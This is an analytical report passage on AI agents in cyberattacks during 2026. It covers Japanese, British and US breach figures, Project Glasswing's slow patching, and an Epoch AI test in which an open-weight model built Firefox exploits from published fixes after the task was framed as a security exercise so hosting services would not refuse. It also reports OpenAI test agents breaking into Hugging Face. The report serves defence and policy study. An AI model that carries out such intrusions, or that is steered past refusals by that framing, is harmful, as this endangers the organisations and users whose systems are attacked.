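Other criminals did steal valuable data. Claims Journal reports that in August the Israeli firm Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organisations. It also reports that in September Gambit documented agent-driven breaches at 25 companies, with the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records. Of the other Cairn operators Fagerland watched, one stole many card details and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three separate attackers used Cairn.

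The attack on OpenCode, an AI coding platform, is one of the few with a figure for money lost. On 18 October its founder, Dax Raad, wrote that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems continuously for 48 hours. The company said the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users. Forlini reports that they spent the users' money and that some people lost as much as $1,700. Because that figure is the upper end of the losses, multiplying it by the number of victims would badly overstate the total.

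The number of stolen records does not measure losses. A bank may cancel a stolen card before anyone uses it, and then it pays only for a replacement card and some staff time. But 600,000 cards are valuable to criminals, and it would be surprising if none of them led to fraud.

### Japan's 830 reports

Japan has the clearest official numbers. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, adds that the total since 1 April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a figure of 303 reports for September.

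Per day, that makes about 10 reports in September and 52 in October:

**(830 ÷ 16) ÷ (303 ÷ 30) ≈ 5.1**

The 830 cases are breaches, not attempted attacks. Of these, 588 (71%) affected fewer than 100,000 people, and four affected more than 10 million each, out of only six that large since April. The widely quoted total of 260 million people is more than twice Japan's population because it counts people again for each breach that affected them. In one respect the total is too low, because it leaves out breaches at financial and telecommunications firms.

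Part of the rise could come from companies discovering older breaches. When well-known companies announce break-ins every day, others search their logs, and some will find an August break-in that they then report in October. The commission counts breaches by the date of the report, so the true increase was probably more gradual than the increase in its count. Japan's requirement that companies report a breach within three to five days of discovering it can't explain why October differed from September, because it has been in force since 2022.

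Double counting may also have contributed to the increase, because many companies store data with the same cloud provider and one attack on the provider can produce dozens of reports. At September's pace, there would have been about 162 reports in 16 days, rather than 830. Double counting could explain the whole increase only if the other 668 or so, 80% of the total, were extra reports of the same attacks and September had no such duplicates. That share seems too high, though a smaller one is quite likely.

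There is also direct evidence of attackers using AI. *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), by the Japanese security firm GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ, reports that the firm traced break-ins to an attacker's server and found Artex running there. The server had about 20 targets, almost all Japanese, and nine of them ran sites in the same line of business. The firm then found six more AI attack servers aimed mainly at Japan, each targeting its own set of industries, from insurance to gift cards. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) adds that eight companies disclosed leaks in September or October.

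By mid-November, a Japanese-led investigation had found around 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700 of them (The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026)). Most of them hosted tools such as Artex, which searched for weaknesses and stole configuration files.

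A thousand servers could belong to far fewer attackers. The firm that found the seven servers thinks the attackers set up a separate machine for each campaign, and it sees the same methods in attacks on South Korean financial institutions that began in late September. A few busy groups could therefore account for much of the October rise in Japan. If so, the rise is real but might fade when those groups turn to another country or the police catch them.

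Japan may also be a special case. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreigners who couldn't read Japanese, and that AI has removed this protection. Consistent with this, one attacker's agents could produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. If so, AI still caused the rise, but part of the increase is a one-off, as Japan catches up with countries that never had the protection. A fivefold rise in Japan would then be a poor basis for forecasts about Britain or the United States.

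### Britain's marked rise

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statement concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", the agency's name for harnesses such as Artex and Cairn. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Artex was getting the most attention and was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

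The NCSC stressed that the attacks were ordinary. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost less than people. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this may change. It thought good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin).

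*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use, so the rise included successful breaches as well as attempts. The agency judged the rise to be "marked" but did not publish a count.

This can be reconciled with the officials' remark three weeks earlier, reported by Martin, that exploitation had not yet risen along with the number of newly discovered flaws. The attacks used old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, and hardly depended on the new discoveries. The reports may also have taken weeks to reach the agency.

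Britain's count of serious cyber incidents rose sharply and then held fairly steady, so whether attacks have risen depends on the period compared. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks, about four a week, in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before (Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*). The rate was still about four a week in the spring of 2026 and had been fairly steady since the previous October, but the agency now traced most of the incidents to hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

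The number of serious attacks therefore more than doubled before cheap hacking agents were common, then stayed level for months while the agents improved. Evidently, causes other than AI agents can double the count. The figures also stop before the autumn, so they can't show whether the marked rise occurred. The next figures may miss it too, because a hundred small breaches of online shops could leave the number of nationally significant incidents unchanged.

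### The American warnings

The FBI's 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dates the campaigns to "at least October" and places them in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. It names no victims and gives no number of incidents, as ThreatRoundup points out. An earlier FBI alert dated malicious use of Artex to August or earlier.

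That same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Skinner, who reports this, also mentions a series of technology outages at federal agencies and Microsoft in the preceding weeks. Officials attributed most of these to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. People who expect AI attacks will see them in ordinary breakdowns, so headlines are an unreliable basis for counting incidents.

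The British, American and Japanese accounts all place the rise between August and October, soon after the release of Artex. These accounts aren't fully independent, because agencies in an alliance share information, but private companies reached similar conclusions from attackers' own servers. Better detection alone is very unlikely to explain all of these findings.

### The missing money

None of these warnings includes a total for money lost. The best measures would be ransom payments, insurance claims and reported fraud, but figures for all three arrive late. The FBI usually publishes its yearly total of reported cybercrime losses the following spring. A company may take months to work out what a break-in cost, and longer to settle with its insurer.

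Ransomware is the obvious place to look for a rise because many gangs use it to make money from the access they gain. NCC Group's *Cyber attack methods evolve in November despite attack volume plateauing* (2025) counted 583 ransomware attacks worldwide in November 2025, 2% fewer than in October. These figures predate the wave and can be compared with the same months of 2026. Even then, SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* described more ransomware groups than ever and reported that criminals with limited skill were already using AI, so a higher number in late 2026 would partly continue an older trend. Such counts usually rely on the names that gangs publish to pressure victims, so they miss companies that pay quickly, and they don't measure the sums involved.

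Insurance prices are weak evidence against a rise in losses. On 19 October, Claims Journal reported in a headline that cyber insurance rates were down while risks were up and small businesses were slow to buy cover. If insurers had already seen a surge in claims, they would presumably have raised their prices. But policies usually run for a year, competition can push prices down even as claims rise, and the September campaign was only three weeks old. The small businesses most exposed to cheap attacks are also the least likely to be insured, so many of their losses would never become claims.

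This evidence does not show whether total losses have risen or stayed flat. The individual cases establish only that some losses occurred. The jump in Japanese breach reports implies an equal jump in losses only if the average breach costs as much as before, and there is some reason to doubt that. Agents make it worth attacking targets that no human hacker would have bothered with, and those targets have less to lose. If breaches rose fivefold, total losses would double if the average loss fell by 60% and stay the same if it fell by 80%.

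### How investigators recognise an agent

A victim sees network traffic, which does not reliably show whether a person or an AI agent produced it. The FBI says signs of an agent include making decisions faster than a person, changing a failed request and retrying at once, and using any password as soon as it finds it. Artex sometimes leaves its own name in file names or in the text that identifies a program to a website, and it creates accounts within seconds.

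These signs are useful but not conclusive. Attackers can change the name in a minute or copy it to pose as somebody else, and ordinary scripts are fast too. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 90% of attacks by agents and 20% of attacks by older automated tools are suspiciously fast. If agents run 50 of every 1,000 attacks and older tools run the rest, investigators will see 45 fast attacks by agents and 190 by older tools, so only 19% of the suspicious cases involve an agent. If agents run 300 of the 1,000, the share rises to 66%. The same signs are therefore more likely to indicate an agent when agents are common, and an investigator who assumes agents are common will attribute many attacks to them.

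Servers recovered from attackers are much better evidence, because they can hold the instructions, the choice of model and every step the agents took. The Japanese firm had inferred from a victim's logs that AI was probably responsible, and the attacker's server confirmed it. Check Point, another security company, obtained such records from criminals' copies of Artex. In one campaign, the agents produced more than 400,000 messages about 292 targets, and the attacker gave no instructions after the initial setup (Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*). The agents also made many mistakes.

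Even with access to an attacker's server, investigators can blame the wrong model if they look only at what is installed. Unit 42 found Claude Code in the files of the attacker behind the DeepSeek campaign against 460 targets, but the session logs showed that the attacker had used it only to test connections and had used DeepSeek for the attacks.

A third kind of evidence is developers' records of their own customers, which Anthropic used to find the espionage campaign. But a developer cannot see what people do with other companies' models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers for this reason. Neither developers' records nor exposed servers will reveal a careful operator who runs downloaded weights on a private machine, and nobody knows how many such operators there are.

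"Involving AI" can also mean very different things. The three operations against Japan that The Hacker News describes ranged from one that ran almost entirely on agents to one whose operator used AI only to write tools and scripts. If all three count, the share of attacks involving AI will approach 100% as programmers everywhere, including criminals, adopt AI, and it will no longer measure how many attacks AI caused. Investigators did not know which models had powered any of the three. They summed up the work as "looking for unlocked doors", with far greater capacity to try them.

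### Open models, closed models or better models

The September campaign could have gone ahead in much the same way if DeepSeek had never published any weights but had sold the same model with the same weak safeguards. The hacker's costs were counted in tokens, which suggests rented access rather than a private machine. The hacker also used Claude Code, which runs a closed model, and Fagerland's published estimate doesn't divide the work between it and DeepSeek. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, tags the DeepSeek model as V4.1 Flash, one of the company's cheap versions. Publishing the weights may still have mattered indirectly, since competition between companies that host open models helps keep prices down.

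In other cases, attackers used closed models for much of the hacking. The espionage group used Claude, the extortionists used Cursor, and the amateur who broke into 14 companies used Claude and GPT-5.2. Chinese models are common in the Artex records, according to Mousicos, and they carried out the attack on 460 targets. Attackers seem to use whichever models are cheap and comply with their requests, and since the summer those have more often been open models.

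Any rise in attacks may be due to better models rather than wider access. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common mainly because the tools had "gotten meaningfully better", above all at coding and at using other software. In July, researchers gave an explanation closer to wider access. They said that restricted access, high costs and a lack of reasons to change tactics had held criminals back, and that these barriers were only starting to fall, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). The two explanations overlap a good deal, because better models need less supervision, which also attracts people who could not have supervised them.

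A simple way to divide up a rise is to write the number of breaches as

**B = N × k × s**

where N is the number of active operators, k is the attempts each one makes and s is the share that succeed. Here is an invented example:

| | Spring | Autumn | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active operators (N) | 50 | 150 | 3 times |
| Attempts per operator (k) | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times |
| Success rate (s) | 2% | 4% | 2 times |
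| Breaches (B) | 40 | 600 | 15 times |

In this example, new operators alone would have tripled the breaches. The rest of the increase comes from cheaper attempts and from agents that succeed more often. With real figures, an analyst could tell whether the autumn's breaches seemed to come from many new operators or from a few experienced ones making many attempts. Investigators have partial data on k and s from individual servers, but N is almost unknown.

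The formula still can't show why the newcomers came. Downloaded weights can help because they do not improve. If attacks with one version of an open-weight model keep increasing for months after its release, the increase must come from more operators, better harnesses or lower prices rather than from the model itself. Measuring the effect of better models requires cases where the same operator switches to a stronger model and attacks similar targets with the same harness. The attackers in one Cairn campaign did something like this, so recovered logs may already contain some of the evidence. But the attackers switched only on targets where a weaker model had already failed, and an analyst would have to allow for that.

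Researchers could collect evidence without relying on careless criminals by putting several thousand realistic fake shops online, leaving them unchanged for a year and recording every attempted attack. Because the sites stay the same, a higher success rate would mean that the attackers had improved. If attempts jumped after a company published a model's weights but not after closed models came out, that would suggest open release was a cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have made a good test, since Moonshot sold access to it in October and published its weights in November.

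The decoys would still not measure losses, because a fake shop has no customers. To measure them, insurers and police would have to add questions to the forms that victims already fill in, asking whether investigators found an agent and on what evidence. Analysts could then compare the average cost of breaches with and without agents, and see whether the autumn's many small break-ins caused large losses in total.

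## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same models

Figures on software flaws and fixes show that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. This helps attackers for now, especially against systems whose owners rarely install updates, though total losses will take months to count. The balance could reverse once software makers have fixed the backlog of flaws in old code.

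If an attacker and a software maker use the same model to find the same flaw in a program at the same time, the attacker may have a working attack that day. The maker has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, and every customer has to install it. Equal access to the model therefore doesn't give the two sides equal benefit, even though one fix can protect millions of customers.

How much a partial clean-up helps depends on how the flaws combine. If a network has k flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, and the owner has a chance f of fixing each in time, the chance that no way in remains is

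**P = f^k**

With 20 such flaws, P is about 1% if f is 80%, 36% if f is 95%, and 82% if f is 99%. Most of the protection comes from the last few fixes. But an attack on well-built software often needs several flaws in a row, so a single fix can stop it. If an attack needs three flaws and each has a 20% chance of still being open, it will work only 0.8% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a partial clean-up protects a network with several layers of defence much more than one with a single layer.

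### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to let defenders benefit first. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that the partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

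Those flaws were found, but not necessarily fixed. The best public record of fixes covers a different group, the flaws that Anthropic's own scans found in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the volunteers and companies that maintain the projects, who had patched 75 (14%). Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to design fixes.

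The next update came in early September, days after GLM-5.3's weights became public. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would still be under 2%.

The 0.8% makes the maintainers look slower than they were. Nobody had checked most of the 26,153 findings, and only about 2,300 had reached a maintainer and not been withdrawn. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of those. The work stalled at two stages, while people checked the model's findings and while maintainers wrote patches. By 2 November, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company. The record is incomplete, since VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to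 Anthropic, twice the number of fixes listed.

Checking takes so long partly because the model is often wrong about what matters. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In October, Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool cURL, had looked at 34 of 45 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

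Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Many of these were probably less serious than the 530 in open-source projects, so the comparison is rough. But Opus 4.7 was a weaker model that any business could rent, which suggests that having staff who can change the code matters more than the best model.

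### A head start of 143 days

Glasswing's head start lasted until attackers could download a comparable model. The release of GLM-5.3 is the natural end point, because Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 partners begin using Mythos Preview |
| 22 May | 45 | Maintainers have patched 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws |
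| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations |
| 14 August | 129 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| about 28 August | 143 | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 8 September | 154 | Garrity counts 202 open-source fixes |
| 2 November | 209 | The count reaches 217 |

The first partners had 143 days (4.7 months), near the bottom of AISI's range of four to seven months for the diffusion lag. The organisations in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had at most 87 days. Everyone else depended on their suppliers' fixes.

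A flaw found on the first day gets the full benefit of the head start, and one found later gets less. If checking and reporting take v days, the fix takes w and installation takes i, defenders have to find the flaw by

**latest day = 143 − (v + w + i)**

| Route to a fix | v | w | i | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm with automatic updates | 7 | 14 | 7 | 115 (31 July) |
| Open-source project with slow customers | 28 | 14 | 90 | 11 (18 April) |
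| Overloaded open-source project with slow customers | 28 | 90 | 90 | 65 days before the launch |

Two of these delays have some support, and the other values are assumptions. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average is probably too low, because it presumably covers only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 flaws were still waiting for a patch. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

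On these assumptions, the head start was long enough for firms that control both the code and the updates, but far too short for customers who take three months to install them. A lag of seven months instead of 4.7 would have added about 70 days, just enough time to fix the overloaded project's flaws if defenders had found them in the first few days.

Some of the unfixed flaws may be those attackers are most likely to find. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody else had found and patched before Anthropic reported them. Between September and November, the number that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Some may be duplicates of each other, but VulnCheck thinks other people had found many of them first. If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals with a comparable model will probably find them too, so known but unfixed flaws become more dangerous as models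 spread.

### Six Firefox releases

A finished fix can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes in the source code, described as ordinary improvements, before it releases the version that contains them. The patch gap therefore begins before users can install the fix.

Ament and colleagues, of Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this. They gave the model one Firefox release at a time, some simple tools and everything public on release day (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and left it alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox.

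GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each release cost about $1,000 in model use. None of the services hosting the model refused to help. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same.

The low price depends on a lot of earlier work. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal might need less, because they could practise on the real internet, but would probably still pay for some failed attempts. Lambert pointed out that the criminal would also have to get people to visit the page.

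Six successes out of six is a small sample. Even if the six versions had been independent, the result would fit a true success rate as low as 54%. They were not independent, because they were three main versions and a minor update to each, and the attacks on the most recent ones all relied on the same second flaw, which Mozilla did not know about. GLM-5.3 rediscovered that flaw in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and this one fix should make similar attacks harder and may stop many of them.

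The same method failed against Google Chrome, even after about $100,000 of model use. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better prompt or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Closed models could already do some of this. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and, without source code, from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows. GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't mean that it did better, because Anthropic counted successes per patch, while GLM-5.3 needed only one success per release and could choose the fixes that looked most useful. The Windows result suggests that keeping source code secret will not close the patch gap.

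### Weekly releases

Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. A simple calculation shows how much that should help. If a maker releases every T days, publishes fixes at random times in between and includes each in the next release, and an attacker needs b days to build an attack, the average time for which the attack works before the fix ships is

**(T − b)² ÷ 2T**

This holds when b is smaller than T. Otherwise, the fix always ships first.

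| Time between releases | Attack takes 2 days | Attack takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| 7 days | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| 1 day | none | 3 hours |

Moving from four-weekly to weekly releases cuts exposure to the slower attacker by about 85% and to the faster one by 78%. Makers can therefore gain more by releasing sooner than attackers gain by working four times as fast. Real projects do worse, because testing may hold a fix back for more than one release, but they can do better by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

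Neither measure helps customers who don't install the release. Epoch AI's team worries less about browsers, which mostly update themselves, than about routers and phones, where an update can take weeks or months to arrive. Smaller projects may also have very little time. Cornelißen mentions that somebody scanned one OCaml programmer's proposed security fix ten minutes after it appeared.

### Hugging Face and the refused logs

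Defenders also use models to detect intruders and work out what they did. Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security alerts. During the July break-in by OpenAI's test agents, it linked several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the intruders' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that it would usually have taken days.

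The company ran the agents using GLM-5.2 on its own machines because the filters on the commercial services it tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Developers were already lifting some filters for defenders they had vetted. By May, Anthropic had started its Cyber Verification Program for professionals in fields such as vulnerability research and penetration testing. In June, OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But an organisation has no time to apply for access during a break-in, and Hugging Face had not anticipated the refusals.

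Anthropic expanded its programme in October, and the lowest of three tiers now explicitly covers incident response. Anthropic tested the tiers on 50 attack scenarios with Claude Opus 5.5:

| Access | Scenarios blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 |
| Defense Access, which covers incident response | 46 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised attacks | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 scenarios, as many as it did with no safeguards. A low tier that refuses nearly all attacks but accepts attack logs would meet an investigator's needs. These results do not show that Defense Access works that way, because the test measures only whether the model will carry out an attack.

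Verified access arranged in advance would therefore probably have solved the problem of refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the logs, and the stolen passwords in them, off its own machines. It did not yet know which model had attacked it, and sending the logs to an OpenAI model would have given the evidence to the company whose agents were responsible.

So an open-weight model still had a use that verified access could not replace, but it didn't have to be the most dangerous one available. Sorting through logs takes much less hacking skill than building a browser exploit, and GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from some capable open-weight model, but weak evidence that they need each stronger one.

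### October's flood of fixes

Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in its October release, up from 975 in September and about 100 a month before June (Dontje, 2026, *There's only so much code*). Cisco's security group Talos, which reported those figures, attributes most of the rise to AI models working through old code in major products. Across all software, Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

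Attackers have exploited very few of these flaws. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, 85 of them critical, and attackers had already exploited one (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Many of the flaws are also recent, so attackers have had little time to use them.

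Talos found that total disclosures rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. The share of flaws that attackers exploit therefore fell by about a third:

**1.37 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.67**

Although the share fell, the number of exploited flaws rose. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that had already been published, rather than to a surge in zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to search for new flaws.

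In a case from February, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more were within a week. The agent was working for defenders, but attackers used its finding before many customers could act on it. This speed is common among flaws that attackers do use. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

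Two October emergencies were more serious than the rest. One involved flaws in PHP. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* reports that attackers began trying to exploit them on 17 October, four days before their public disclosure. One attacker combined them with another flaw to take over 24 firewalls and a management server. The other emergency involved a flaw in Brotli, which many programs use to decompress data. Attackers were exploiting it by 27 October.

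The other alerts made these two harder to pick out. A critical advisory for VMware's software covered several flaws, one of which scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity. Broadcom, the maker, knew of no attacks on any of them. A small team that treats every flaw in such an advisory as an emergency has less time for PHP. Makers bundle patches, so customers don't have to install 1,415 of them separately, but they must still test that the bundle doesn't break anything.

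The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain, which to Lambert "seems like the system working". That is plausible for a few weeks, since much repair work was under way. Lasting strain would be less reassuring, because experienced responders take years to train, and if they are all busy, an intruder can stay longer in the next victim's network and do more damage.

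### Microsoft, a web shop and an old router

Large software firms gain the most because they have the source code, engineers to check what a model finds, and a way to deliver fixes. Dontje says the pressure on large vendors is manageable "for now", though Talos has had to put more resources into keeping up with their announcements. These firms were also the first to get Mythos Preview.

Volunteer maintainers receive the same findings but lack the staff to handle them. Dontje says open-source projects are "getting flooded". Their delays affect large firms too, because commercial products contain a lot of open-source code. AI can also write patches, but The Hacker News notes that these can introduce new security risks, so somebody still has to review them.

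A small company that runs a web shop gains mainly through its suppliers. If it rents the shop from a hosting firm that installs updates within a day, it benefits from Glasswing even if it has never heard of the project. If it runs an old copy of PHP on its own server, attackers can learn from each published fix about a flaw that the server still has. The company could also use an agent to check its own site for forgotten passwords and exposed control panels, which were behind many of the autumn's break-ins and which no supplier's patch can fix. The agent would cost only a few dollars, but the company has to know to run it and then act on the results.

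Owners of equipment that rarely gets updates gain least. A router in a warehouse may run for years without anyone logging in to it, and its maker may have stopped supporting it. Google found that 14% of the flaws exploited between January and August were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. These devices are connected to the internet by design and can give an intruder a way into everything behind them. The owner of equipment that can't get fixes can only replace it, disconnect it or put something more secure in front of it, and a better model helps very little with any of these.

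The same model can therefore help Microsoft defend itself while helping attackers hack the warehouse. Whether defenders gain overall depends on how much valuable data and equipment each kind of owner has, as well as on what the model can do.

### After the backlog

Dontje expects the surge to end because there is only so much old code. In the past, when researchers learned to look for a new kind of flaw, reports of it rose sharply and then levelled off. If developers also have models check new code before release, fewer flaws will reach customers. Anthropic similarly describes an "interim period", in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by a period in which hacking is much rarer.

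The long-run level depends on two rates. If developers add n flaws a month to software in use, and defenders remove a share r of the existing flaws each month, the number settles at

**F = n ÷ r**

Suppose developers add 100 flaws a month and defenders remove 10% of the existing flaws each month, so the total settles at 1,000. If AI checks cut new flaws to 30 a month and raise the removal rate to 20%, the total falls to about 210 after one year and eventually settles at 150. These numbers are invented, but they show that a large improvement need not take a decade.

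The danger from software flaws can rise even as their total number falls. A flaw that nobody has discovered does no harm, but the models are currently turning unknown flaws into public ones. During the adjustment, there may be many more flaws that attackers know about and customers haven't patched. A warehouse router that never gets patched keeps its flaws until somebody unplugs it.

There are also reasons to doubt that the total number of flaws will settle. Each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones could not, starting a new surge of discoveries before people have dealt with the last. Developers now use AI to write much more code, so the number of flaws could rise even if each thousand lines contains fewer. The growing number of duplicates in Anthropic's records is weak evidence that the total may settle, since searchers who keep finding the same flaws may be running out of new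 ones that current models can find. This evidence would be stronger if Anthropic separated flaws that outsiders had found first from those that its own scans had found twice.

The case that security will improve in the long run is fairly good for software that updates itself, but poor for equipment that doesn't. The length of the adjustment is much less certain. It depends on hiring, testing and replacing old machines, and a better model doesn't by itself speed up any of these.

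### Patching data that would decide it

It isn't enough to know whether attackers or defenders have sped up more. For each vulnerable system, the useful number is how long it stays unpatched after a working attack is in use:

**exposed days = installation day − first attack day, or zero if that is negative**

In this invented example, attackers become ten times faster, moving from day 30 after disclosure to day 3:

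| Owner | Installs, before AI | Installs, after AI | Exposed before | Exposed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | day 14 | day 5 | 0 days | 2 days |
| Small company | day 60 | day 20 | 30 days | 17 days |
| Owner of an old router | day 365 | day 365 | 335 days | 362 days |

The small company becomes only three times faster at patching, but its exposure falls by almost half. The large firm is slightly worse off, even though it patches within five days, because it used to finish patching before the attacks began and now doesn't.

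Existing data do not allow this calculation. The gap of nearly 12 weeks between Rapid7's one week and Moody's three months is not a reliable measure of exposure, because the two companies studied different flaws and systems, and neither figure describes all owners. Scanning companies could publish the share of internet-facing systems that remain vulnerable 1, 7, 30 and 90 days after each disclosure, broken down by type of owner. Those figures would cover websites and routers, but insurers or managed security firms would have to supply the figures for machines inside a company.

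Anthropic could help by dating each fix in its record. Garrity points out that Anthropic updates the record in occasional large batches, so readers can't tell from the dates when anything happened. With real dates, and the same information from Glasswing's partners, an analyst could compare flaws in partners' products with similar flaws in products whose makers had no early access. If attackers exploited clearly fewer of the partners' flaws after August, the head start worked. The analyst would also need to compare the same products before April, because the partners are mostly rich companies with good security teams.

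If defenders are gaining from the shared models, exposed days should fall during 2027 for small companies as well as large ones, even as attackers get faster. If they fall only for firms that write their own software, wider access will mostly have helped organisations that already had security staff. If they rise for everyone while new flaws keep appearing at October's rate, the conditions of the adjustment period will have become normal.

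## What limits on release, access and operation can achieve

Developers and governments can delay the spread of hacking agents by weeks or months, but nothing they tried in 2026 stopped it. Limits on access to closed models are worth having if defenders keep access. Limits on publishing weights could achieve more, but China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models, has only discussed such limits. Rules for operators would prevent some accidents but do almost nothing to stop criminals.

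### The June order against Anthropic

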